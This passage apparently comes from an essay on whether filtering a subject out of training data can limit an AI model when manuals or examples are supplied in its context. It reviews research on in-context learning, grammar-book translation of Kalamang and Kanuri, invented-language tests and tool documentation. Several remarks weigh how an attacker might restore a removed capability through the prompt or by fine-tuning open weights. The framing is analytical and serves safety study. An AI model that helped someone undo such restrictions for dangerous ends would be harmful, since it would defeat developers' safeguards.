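On functions that were not in its training data, the transformer did about as well as least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, which is optimal here. Its normalised error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy, because using the best of the 32 million sets of coefficients from training would have left an error of about 0.2. On the small problem, least squares gives a slope of (1×3 + 2×6) / (1² + 2²) = 3 and therefore the answer 12.

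Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that both theories can be right about the same kind of model. They compared transformers with two ideal Bayesian predictors. The "memorising predictor" averages over the tasks that actually occurred in training,

M(next | context) = Σ over training tasks w of p(w | context) × f_w(next | context),

while the "generalising predictor" averages over the whole distribution from which those tasks came. In the small problem, the memorising predictor gives 8. If the slopes came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the generalising predictor estimates a slope of 15/6 = 2.5 and gives 10. With ten copies of each example, it would give about 11.8.

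The transformers trained on few distinct tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Those trained on an intermediate number generalised first, then gradually shifted to memorising as training continued. So a model can lose the ability to learn a new task while its performance on familiar ones keeps improving.

It is doubtful that any of this is truly Bayesian in a large language model. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that such models violate the martingale property. Under this property, when the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian expects the next data point to leave her prediction unchanged on average, but the models' predictions drift.

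**Imitating gradient descent.** Training usually adjusts weights by gradient descent, which means changing them step by step in the direction that reduces the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the same prediction as one such step without changing any of its own weights. For a linear model that predicts Wx, a step with learning rate η on N examples is

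ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (W x_i − y_i) x_i.

If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, the two examples give ΔW = 0.1 × (3×1 + 6×2) = 1.5, so the prediction for an input of 4 is 1.5 × 4 = 6.

Now do it by attention. Let each example's input be its key and its output be its value, and let the new input, 4, be the query. The matches are 1×4 = 4 and 2×4 = 8. Multiplying them by the values gives 4×3 + 8×6 = 60, and scaling by η/N = 0.1 gives 6 again. The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. A second step would give 9 and a third 10.5, on the way to 12. (A learning rate of 0.4 happens to get there in one step, and training can tune the rate to suit the tasks.)

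This construction leaves out the softmax, the exponential formula in step 4 of attention, and packs each input and its output into a single token. Under these conditions, a trained attention layer performed the same as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. They expected this to explain only a limited part of what happens in full transformers. Deeper versions beat plain gradient descent by correcting for the shape of the error surface, and other researchers have argued that transformers must use even faster methods.

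Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped most of the simplifying conditions and got a weaker but more general result. Let a be the output of attention without some piece of context, δ the change that the context makes to that output, and W the weights of the next layer. Define

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Then (W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ), so the model with the context gives exactly the same output as a model without it whose weights have changed slightly. Nobody actually makes this change, and it differs from token to token, but the equivalence explains precisely why a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. A developer who releases W in effect also releases every W + ΔW that some context can produce.

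The result holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so it can't explain why the changes are useful. Dherin and colleagues also write the changes as steps of gradient descent, but point out that almost any series of additions to the weights can be written that way. Describing in-context learning as gradient descent is therefore less informative than it seems, except in the simplified cases where the steps have been shown to reduce a sensible error.

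Much of this evidence comes from models thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and trained on numbers instead of language. It shows that a transformer can contain a learning algorithm and that ordinary training can produce one, but not which algorithm a large language model uses to learn from a chemistry textbook, or whether it uses only one.

### Recognising a task and learning one

If the context only helps a model choose among tasks it already knows, and can't help it fit a new one, then a model that doesn't know a subject can't learn it from a manual. In that case, the first premise of the argument fails.

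Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, designed an experiment to separate recognizing a task from learning it in real language models. They used 16 classification datasets, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, and three families of models, up to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In one condition the examples had correct labels. In another the labels were random, so the examples could show the model what kind of task it faced but not which label went with which kind of text. In a third, they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as 0 and 1, and changed the assignment from prompt to prompt, so a model could score well only by learning the assignment from the examples.

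With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about ten points above chance after eight examples. Larger models and more examples improved this only slightly. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, while large ones improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT scored as well as they did with ordinary correct labels. The gains were smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

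Recognition is present even in small models and soon levels off, while learning improves with model size and the number of examples. This is a problem for capability limits, because developers keep making models larger and context windows longer.

The learning in these experiments was modest, though. A model in the symbol condition had to learn that 1 meant "positive" in this prompt, but it could already tell an enthusiastic review from a hostile one. Pan and her co-authors concede that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. Garg's transformers learned coefficients that were new to them, but only after millions of practice problems of the same type. Neither experiment shows a model learning a subject whose basic ideas it lacks.

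Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, traced the two abilities to different attention heads in models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Recognition heads shift the model's internal state towards the set of possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Learning heads turn it towards the correct label within that set. Induction heads, which copy labels from earlier examples, mostly overlap with the recognition heads, which helps explain why they sometimes promote a wrong label.

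In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that the general category of a task can be identified from a model's internal state throughout the context. However, the representation that enables another copy of the model to do the task appears only at certain tokens. The model seems to form this representation just before using it.

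### Dependence on the training mix

If models acquire their ability to learn from the variety in their training data, they should learn less well on tasks unlike anything in that data. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested this on small transformers trained on several families of functions. The models were nearly optimal on the families in their training mix. A model trained half on functions that use all 20 inputs and half on functions that use only two could identify the family from the examples, and did about as well on each as a model trained only on that family.

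The models did badly on functions outside their training mix. A model that had learned both straight lines and sine waves could fit either one, but its predictions were erratic when the examples came from a sum of the two in which both contributed substantially. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies far outside the usual training range.

The model had learned both parts but couldn't combine them. If language models worked the same way, capability limits would be much more durable than the argument implies, because dangerous projects usually combine things in ways that no training document does. But Yadlowsky and colleagues left open whether their result applies to language models. They tried to train a version that handled the numbers as tokens, as a language model would, but couldn't reduce its error. It also isn't clear what would count as one family of tasks in natural language.

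Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that a transformer trained on diverse enough tasks can generalize beyond them. Each task was a linear function with ten coefficients, treated as a point on a sphere. They trained models on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them on tasks from the whole sphere. With narrow caps, the models did well only inside the cap. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole (135 with noisy data), the models did well across the whole sphere.

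An ideal Bayesian who assumed the training tasks were the only tasks would never guess a point outside the cap, so these models were no longer that kind of Bayesian. The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because a 120-degree cap in ten dimensions already covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and every test task was still a linear function. However, models trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the surface, also generalised somewhat beyond it.

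*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) puts the dependence into a formula. If training tasks follow a distribution π and test tasks a distribution ρ, then

error on ρ ≤ (largest value of ρ/π) × error on π.

The factor grows as the test tasks become rarer in training. A broader training mix keeps it smaller but makes the model somewhat less accurate on common tasks. If a filter has removed a subject completely, π is zero and the factor is infinite, so the formula doesn't guarantee success. It doesn't show that the model will fail either, because it is only an upper bound.

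The length of the training context matters too. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) treat context and weights as alternative places to keep information. Let I_k be the least information about a task that a model with context size k must hold in its weights to reach a given accuracy. They prove that I_m ≤ I_k when m > k, because a longer context can supply some of what the weights would otherwise have to store.

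Models appear to make use of this. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters to answer questions on health, economics, law and psychology, giving them eight documents with each question. Models trained with more documents from the question's field did better when tested with helpful documents, but worse when tested with misleading documents or none. Developers who train models to make heavy use of documents may therefore be widening the gap between a model's score with an empty context and its score with a manual.

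### Many examples

A context window of a million tokens can hold thousands of examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) covers 18 datasets and concludes that the main difficulty has moved from choosing the best examples to collecting enough of them to fill the window. When there were too few real examples, adding artificially generated ones improved performance by 5%.

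But more isn't always better. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compares 128 randomly chosen examples with 1,024:

| Task | 128 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a question into steps (Break) | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Turning requests into programs (SMCalFlow) | 38.2 | 52.7 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 61.6 | 55.1 |
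| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 86.6 | 77.6 |

The two tasks that improved require the model to write in an unusual format, which it has to learn from the examples. Judging sentences and choosing continuations are closer to what it already does, so it may have had little to learn from extra examples, and a longer context may have hurt its performance. That would fit Pan's findings on recognition and learning, though four tasks are too few to confirm this explanation.

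In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose as examples were added to the context, peaked, and then fell sharply beyond about 900 examples, whereas fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Three examples in the context worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. An attacker with a few pages of good material may therefore do best to put it in the context, while one with a huge archive and access to the weights would do better to retrain the model.

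Long worked solutions can do even more harm. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that replacing random examples with longer ones from harder problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5% in settings where examples already helped less than step-by-step reasoning. The length impaired the model's reasoning, and the examples distracted it from the problem at hand. One possible remedy is to have a model first extract the useful knowledge from the examples, then answer from those notes. The same could be done with a manual, so a document that is too long to use whole may still be useful.

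### What written reasoning adds

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them do more steps of computation in a row. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do before it produces a token. If each layer did one step of gradient descent, a model with 32 layers could do at most 32 steps per token.

Written reasoning gets around this. Once the model has written a token, it can attend to that token when producing the next one. An intermediate result from the top layer goes back into the bottom layer, and the model can build on it with another pass through every layer.

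On the small problem, a model could write that 3 ÷ 1 = 3 and 6 ÷ 2 = 3, that the rule must be to multiply by three, and that 4 × 3 = 12. It only needs to divide, multiply and check whether a rule fits every example, so it doesn't need a built-in method for fitting lines. With a programming manual, it can find the relevant command, copy its syntax, draft a line of code and compare the draft with the manual.

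Reasoning doesn't supply facts missing from both the weights and the context, and a mistake in an early step stays in the context. But it gives a model a general way to combine pieces of knowledge, which Yadlowsky's transformers lacked when they were given the sum of a line and a wave.

### Building the missing piece from known parts

There is evidence that language models can combine known parts even without writing the steps down. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines "off-by-one addition", in which the model sees examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. To continue the pattern, the model has to do ordinary addition, which it knows, and then add one. The paper proposes a mechanism that closely resembles an induction head, except that the heads carry forward the extra step, "add one", instead of a particular token.

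If in-context learning generally works like this, a capability limit should fail most easily where the model can build the missing capability from parts it already has. If a model has learned logic, arithmetic and several other programming languages, removing Python from its training data mostly removes names and notation, which a manual lists. Removing one branch of virology while leaving the rest of biochemistry creates a similar but somewhat wider gap. A filter that also removes the supporting science should be more durable, because the material supplied in the context would have to teach that science first, and all of it would have to fit there and still be usable. Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the internet, is an intermediate test, because a model that was never trained on its words has still learned what a verb or a suffix is.

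## Learning to translate a language from a grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers but a thorough grammar book. If a model can translate Kalamang only when the book is in its context, it most likely learned from the book.

### The Kalamang benchmark

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language*, turned this idea into a test. Their materials were the grammar book, which is about 500 pages long and was written by co-author Eline Visser, a word list with more than 3,000 entries, and some 400 sentences paired with their translations. Models translated 50 new sentences in each direction, as did a person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials.

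The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and compares the character sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation. Let P be the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. Then

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R).

The score is 48 when P = 0.4 and R = 0.5, but 42 when the values are swapped, so omissions lower the score more than superfluous additions do. A variant called chrF++ also counts overlapping words, which makes it more sensitive to word order. A model with no knowledge of the language can still score 10 points or more on either measure, probably because some letters match by chance and it can copy names.

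The best model results in 2023 came from Anthropic's Claude 2, which received word list entries, parallel examples and about 100,000 tokens of the grammar. It scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, compared with 51.6 and 57.0 for the human. Tanzer et al. discuss one sentence whose translation could almost be guessed from the word list entries alone. The extra grammar text made Claude's translation of that sentence more faithful but also more awkward.

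Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in early 2024, had a context window large enough for the whole book. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 59.1 for translation into Kalamang, compared with the human's 57.0. Google's technical report claimed only that the model translates into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content". Slator, a translation trade publication, likened this to the claims of human parity that occasionally appear in headlines, in its article *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, however, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) count Google's report among the studies in which models fell short of the human.

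A two-point lead is weak evidence in either case. When Shaw and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on Kalamang and resampled the test sentences to estimate the uncertainty, the standard deviation was about 3 points.

The human score is also an unreliable benchmark, and it comes from only one learner. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that this person may have picked up some Kalamang from the test sentences while working through them, an advantage the models didn't have if each sentence came in a fresh session. Google then asked the same person, who wasn't fluent, to rate the model's translations alongside their own. The test sentences were few, short and easy. Visser wrote her book to describe the language for other linguists, so a human or machine learning from it is unlikely to get far beyond basic competence.

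For capability limits, how much the materials improve a model's translation matters more than how the model compares with a person. GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 on Kalamang with no materials and 58.2 with the grammar and the parallel examples. If OpenAI had kept Kalamang out of the training data to stop the model from translating it, one long prompt would have undone most of the effect.

### Examples and explanations

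A grammar book contains many translated examples as well as prose that explains the rules. A model could learn a good deal from the examples alone, and the scores above don't show whether it did. Aycock and colleagues separated the prose from the examples to find out.

Linguists usually print an example with a gloss, which gives the meaning or function of each part, and then a translation. Here is one from Kalamang that means "The dog ate the fish, after he ate":

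| Kalamang | Gloss | Explanation of the gloss |
|---|---|---|
| bal | dog | |
| se | IAM | roughly "already" |
| sor=at | fish=OBJ | the ending =at marks the object |
| na | consume | |
| ma | 3SG | he, she or it |
| se | IAM | roughly "already" |
| nan=i | consume=PLNL | the ending =i links this verb to the next |
| koyet | finish | |

A careful reader can see from this that the object comes before the verb and takes the ending =at. Given the word for another animal, she could write a new sentence on the same pattern. A grammar gives such rules explicitly in its prose, but to use one, a model has to find it among hundreds of pages, determine that it applies and build a sentence that follows it. Given a similar example, the model can copy most of the sentence and change a word or two, which is close to what induction heads do.

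The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and pooled the benchmark's sentences into one test of 100. They divided the book into its examples, together with pairs of translated words and phrases, and everything else. The examples made up about 18% of the text. They also put the example sentences into a tidier format, with and without glosses. These are some of the chrF++ scores:

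| Material in the context | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Sentence pairs without glosses | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentence pairs with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
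| A few similar examples for each word | about 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang compared with an empty context, but a plain word list a ninth as long did better. Adding all 81,300 words of explanation to the examples raised the score into Kalamang by 3.6 points and slightly lowered the score into English.

Aycock and colleagues attribute even the 3.6 points to vocabulary. For each prompt, they counted how many of the different words in the test also occurred in the prompt, and this count predicted the translation score well. The prompt's length did not predict the score. The whole book scored about as high as one would expect from the test words it contains. The regression covers only a small set of prompts, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from the explanations, but the scores can be explained without one.

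Examples and descriptions are not fully separate, however, because a gloss is itself a description. The label OBJ on *sor=at*, for instance, is a small piece of grammatical analysis. Adding glosses to the bare sentence pairs raised the score for translation into Kalamang by 7.1 points but did not improve translation into English, probably because a translator into Kalamang has to choose the right endings, while a translator into English can often ignore them. Glosses also serve as a word-by-word dictionary, so some of the gain may again come from vocabulary. Still, Gemini seems to have used grammatical information that was attached to the sentence it described, and to have made little use of the same sort of information in a chapter of prose.

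For the last row of the table, the researchers retrieved the five most similar examples from the book for each word in the sentence to be translated. With these prompts, which averaged about 800 words, the model scored 4.5 points higher on translation into Kalamang than it did with the whole book. Someone who tests a model only with the full book may therefore underestimate what it can do with a better selection from it.

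Adding more parallel examples also helped. Given the book's sentence pairs, the word list and the benchmark's 400 further parallel examples, Gemini scored 40.7 translating into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. With the whole book in place of its sentence pairs, it scored 43.7 and 46.1, but the input was almost four times as long.

A grammar book could lower translation scores in languages the model already knew a little. Translating from English into Guarani, Gemini scored 26.6 with no materials, 25.8 with the examples from a Guarani grammar, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with only its explanations. Scores for Nepali hardly changed, whichever materials the researchers supplied.

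Translation may be the wrong task for a grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore tried two others, telling a real Kalamang sentence from a scrambled copy and writing the gloss for a sentence. They also tried replacing the book's explanations with a list of standard facts about the language, such as its word order, from a linguists' database. Combined with the book's examples, this list gave the best results on both tasks. On glossing, it got 46.1% of the word parts right, against 45.4% for the examples alone, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations alone. The gain over the examples alone amounts to only a handful of word parts on a test of 447 words. The drop from adding the book's explanations to the examples is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

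People usually learn to solve problems of this kind more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than from unexplained ones. Gemini did about as well without the explanations, and Aycock and colleagues cautiously suggest that models and people may learn to translate differently. They also say their results don't mean that language models can't understand books in general. The results may depend on the model they tested, a small one from 2024. GPT-4.1, a year newer, scored 44.7 chrF on Kalamang with only the grammar, 56.7 with only parallel examples and 58.2 with both. With the grammar alone, it did about as well as Claude 2 had with the complete materials, but the examples still helped it more than the grammar did.

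They also tried changing a model's weights, by fine-tuning NLLB-1.3B, a small translation model, on the book's sentence pairs. This took an hour on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 into Kalamang, practically the same as Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, where Gemini did better. Someone with a small amount of good data and a model whose weights are public therefore doesn't need a long context window.

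### Harder sentences and native speakers

Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, so researchers have little chance to ask them about the translations. Shaw and colleagues used Kanuri instead, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but few digital resources. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981, corrected the scan by hand and extracted 2,001 parallel examples. No digital copy had existed before, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have trained on one.

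The researchers wrote new English sentences instead of taking them from the grammar. One set used ordinary dictionary words and the other used terms from health care and humanitarian aid. Native speakers supplied the reference translations. GPT-4.1 received a dictionary or glossary with either the full grammar or only its parallel examples. A linguist who knew little or no Kanuri translated 102 sentences from the first set using the dictionary and the full grammar.

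Native speakers then compared these translations with those by other native speakers and chose the more natural one, without seeing the English. To judge accuracy, the researchers had native speakers translate everything back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer to the original. A score of 100 in the table would mean that the judges chose the learner's version as often as the native speaker's.

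| Dictionary sentences | chrF | Naturalness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no materials | 13.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, full grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1, parallel examples | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist, full grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

Even at the model's best, the judges preferred its meaning to the native speaker's only about one time in seven, and its style about one time in thirteen. On the humanitarian sentences, accuracy rose to 35.3 with either set of materials, perhaps because the glossary often supplied whole phrases. Some translations failed completely. For example, the model translated advice to keep away from anyone shouting in public as something about a person who investigates where meetings take place.

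These scores are far below the ones for Kalamang, largely because the test sentences were harder. They were long, and some were about subjects such as protective gear for a grass cutter. On simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, GPT-4.1 reached 32.6 with the parallel examples. The Kalamang scores came from short, easy sentences, so they probably overstate how much of a language a model can learn from one book.

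The linguist's result suggests that the model's shortcomings are partly due to the materials. If a trained person with the same books does no better, the books may not contain what a good translation requires, such as how people actually phrase things. If so, the argument's second premise, that the relevant material is within reach, fails here, and a better learner wouldn't fix that. One linguist's result is only weak evidence for this.

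The full grammar did no better than the parallel examples alone in either the human judgments or chrF, although it contained all of them. Most of the differences are within one standard deviation, but they agree with earlier work. Shaw and colleagues report that Hus and Anastasopoulos tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages in 2024, and that in all but three it did better with just the dictionary and parallel examples than when it also had the full book. Shaw and colleagues also suggest that adding the explanatory part of a grammar may continue to make translations worse however advanced AI becomes, which seems too strong. An ideal reader could ignore pages that didn't help, so any harm must come from the reader's difficulty in picking out what matters in 300,000 tokens, and newer models may be better at that.

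### Prior exposure

All these results depend on the model not knowing the language beforehand, and it's easy to be wrong about that. In March 2024, shortly after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, a user of the social network X reported that the model had learned Circassian, a language of the Caucasus, from translated examples in the prompt. The user believed the model had no earlier knowledge of the language, but later apologised for a flawed method, according to a reader's note on the post preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024). Claude's training data had apparently included Circassian, and the model could already speak it, though not perfectly.

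The note is by an anonymous reader, but the mistake it describes is easy to make, because knowledge that is hard to elicit can look from outside like knowledge the model lacks. If the ability is present but weak, a few thousand examples may do little more than show the model which language to use and what a good answer looks like. The model is then closer to recognising a task than to learning one, and a researcher may credit the context with an ability that came from the weights.

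Testing a model without any materials partly checks whether it already knows the language, provided the tester tries several ways of asking. With no materials, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.0 translating into Kalamang and 26.6 into Guarani, a fair sign that it had learned some Guarani and hardly any Kalamang in training. But Kalamang won't stay unfamiliar to models, because Visser's grammar is freely licensed and available to download, and researchers keep writing papers that discuss its examples. A 2026 model that does well on the benchmark may have been trained on the book.

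### Invented languages

Petty and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing the languages. Each test gives the model a formal grammar that defines two languages at once, and a sentence in one of them to translate into the other. A small illustration of theirs uses English and Japanese. One of its rules is

VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩,

which means that a verb phrase consists of a verb and then a noun phrase in English, but of a noun phrase and then a verb in Japanese. Other rules pair up words, such as "open" with *akemasu* and "the box" with *hako wo*. Applying them turns "open the box" into *hako wo akemasu*. In the actual tests a program makes up all the words, so one rule might pair *rutsal* with *bodnodfuwtad*, and no model can have seen either language before.

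The model gets no example translations, only the rules. This makes the test a direct check on learning from description, which Gemini had seemed so bad at. There is also one correct answer (or a small known set), so the researchers can count the translations that are exactly right. With word order like that of English in the first language and verbs at the end in the second, the percentages were as follows:

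| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97 | 98 | 5 |
| 117 | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| 837 | 91 | 58 | 1 |
| 4,037 | 75 | 8 | 0 |
| 8,037 | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Sentence length also mattered, though less. GPT-5 got 95% of sentences of about five words right, and 73% of sentences of about 36 words.

So a strong model can translate from rules alone. This contradicts the broadest reading of Aycock's result, but not the result itself, because a formal rule is far easier to apply than a paragraph of linguistic prose, and GPT-5 is much stronger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Nobody has separated the effects of these two differences.

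On the 57-rule grammar, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model, produced the right set of words in 80% of its answers but put them in the right order in only 5%. In a similar test where both languages had the same word order, it got 89% exactly right. Evidently it could look words up but couldn't rearrange them as the rules required. GPT-5 did almost equally well whether or not the word order differed.

As the grammars grew, they seem to have gained mostly vocabulary, and GPT-5's most common mistakes were also with words. It chose the wrong word from the right language, left a word untranslated, or dropped it. The main obstacle was therefore keeping track of thousands of entries, and understanding any one rule was much less of a problem. A model that could search the grammar with a program instead of relying on attention might avoid many of these errors.

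The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In a second experiment with nominally the same combination of word orders, GPT-5 got only 21% right at 8,026 rules, less than half its score in the first. The steep fall in accuracy is a more reliable finding because it appeared in both experiments. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and stronger models now exist, so its scores are best taken as a lower limit on what current systems can do.

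Other difficulties didn't depend on how complicated the rules were. Models did worse when verbs in the second language had to agree with their subjects and those in the first didn't. Even with the same underlying grammar, they did worse in Cyrillic than in Latin script, and worse still in Hebrew. When the researchers added Hebrew vowel marks, GPT-5 didn't get a single sentence exactly right, even with the smallest grammars. Petty and colleagues think that models tend to write character sequences that were common in their training data, even when the context specifies exactly what to write. If so, a developer's filter might leave a model prone to mistakes in an unfamiliar notation long after it has learned the rules for using it.

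The results on invented languages also show a weakness in the chrF scores used in the earlier studies. With 8,037 rules, GPT-5 averaged a chrF++ of 91 out of 100, although fewer than half its translations were fully correct. A sentence with one wrong noun still shares most of its characters with the right answer. In natural languages, scores can also be too low, because a good translation may use different words from the reference. It is therefore hard to tell from a chrF of 59 on Kalamang how many sentences were usable. Exact accuracy is often the more relevant measure for tasks such as following a technical manual, where a single wrong term can ruin the result.

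### Training the skill itself

All these studies worked with a model's existing ability to use a grammar or a word list. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model better at using linguistic material in general, so that the improvement would carry over to languages it hadn't practised.

Researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on several varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and on seven languages with little written material. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, two dictionary entries for each of its words, a few similar sentences with their translations and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a translation.

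The reward was simply the chrF score of the translation, divided by 100. For each prompt the model produced a group of answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If four answers earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their values of A are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. The reasoning earns nothing directly, so the model is free to find whatever way of using the dictionary and the examples leads to better translations.

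For comparison, the researchers trained other copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the reference translation. All the copies then translated into Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which was in this training. Averages over the five, with chrF on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model and materials | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
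|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full materials | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, no materials | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, full materials | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Supervised fine-tuning halved Qwen's score on the new languages, and the fine-tuned model did worse with the dictionary and examples than without them. But on the Romansh varieties used in training, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning, scoring 0.60 against 0.52. The fine-tuned model had apparently stored a lot of Romansh in its weights and become worse at using a prompt about anything else. The paper also reports an overall average that includes Romansh, in which supervised fine-tuning scores 0.23, slightly above the untrained model, so the drop on the new languages is easy to miss. Kalamang was an exception to this drop, since supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen's score there from 0.26 to 0.29,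 though reinforcement learning raised it to 0.35.

The gain from reinforcement learning disappears when the materials are removed from the prompt, which is good evidence that the model learned to use the materials rather than learning the languages themselves. The languages were "unseen" only in this round of training. Wolof and Guarani have millions of speakers, so Qwen's pre-training data may well have included them. But a little earlier knowledge can't explain why the improvement depends on having the dictionary in the prompt.

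One Kalamang example illustrates the quality of the translations. The reference translation is that Rustam wanted to bathe but felt cold. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote that he wants to wash and feels cold. The supervised version wrote that he wants to wash his hands and left out the cold. Without the materials, both versions wrote fluent English with an unrelated meaning, and one described people eating.

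The researchers then repeated the training and the test, leaving out one kind of material each time. Qwen scored 0.35 on translation into Kalamang with all the materials, 0.33 without the grammar passages, 0.27 without the parallel examples, 0.26 without the dictionary and 0.17 without any of them. So even a model trained with grammar passages gained little from them. This agrees with Aycock, although two short passages chosen for their similar spelling are a poor sample of a grammar book.

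Having materials at the time of use mattered more than having them in training. A version trained without them scored 0.28 translating into Kalamang when it was given them, while a version trained with them scored 0.17 when they were taken away. A developer therefore can't prevent this kind of learning just by leaving dictionaries and worked examples out of the practice problems.

The absolute scores are still low, and no speakers judged the translations. All the practice was in translation, so it is unknown whether the model would also make better use of other texts, such as a chemistry manual. But the training took only one pass through about 23,600 sentence pairs, and the weights of both models are public. If a developer releases an open-weight model that learns poorly from its context, someone else may be able to train it to learn better.

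## Learning tools and programming languages from documentation

Someone who writes a line of code in an unfamiliar programming language can check it by running it, whereas someone who translates a sentence into Kalamang from a grammar book has to ask one of the language's few speakers whether it is right. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools and able to act in a series of steps, can also run the code it writes. A tool is any program, such as a search engine, a calculator or the controls of a greenhouse, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format.

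### How an agent learns to use a tool

Suppose an agent that works for a market garden in Spain is given a new tool for operating the greenhouse vents. The only documentation is the line "set_vent(bay, opening, until) opens the vents in a bay until the given time." On a summer morning, a user wants the vents in bay 3 half open until six in the evening.

1. The description is now in the agent's context. The agent takes "half" to mean 50 per cent and writes the call set_vent(3, 50, "18:00").
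2. The tool returns an error message: the opening must lie between 0 and 1.
3. The agent changes 50 to 0.5 and calls the tool again. The reply confirms that the vents will stay half open until 18:00 UTC.
4. Spanish clocks are two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so the vents would close at eight. The agent notices this and repeats the call with "16:00".

The documentation mentioned neither the scale nor the time zone. The agent learned the scale from an error message. It learned the time zone only because it read the reply to a successful call, which a careless agent would not have checked. Both facts are now in its context, so it can get such requests right at the first attempt for the rest of the session.

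Besides supplying facts that the manual leaves out, running things lets a model pick out its own successes. If a model writes a working program one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, then 20 attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and a test will show which one it was. A translator who is right one time in ten could also write 20 versions of a sentence, but wouldn't know which to hand in. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has misread the manual tends to repeat its mistake, though an error message may put it right.)

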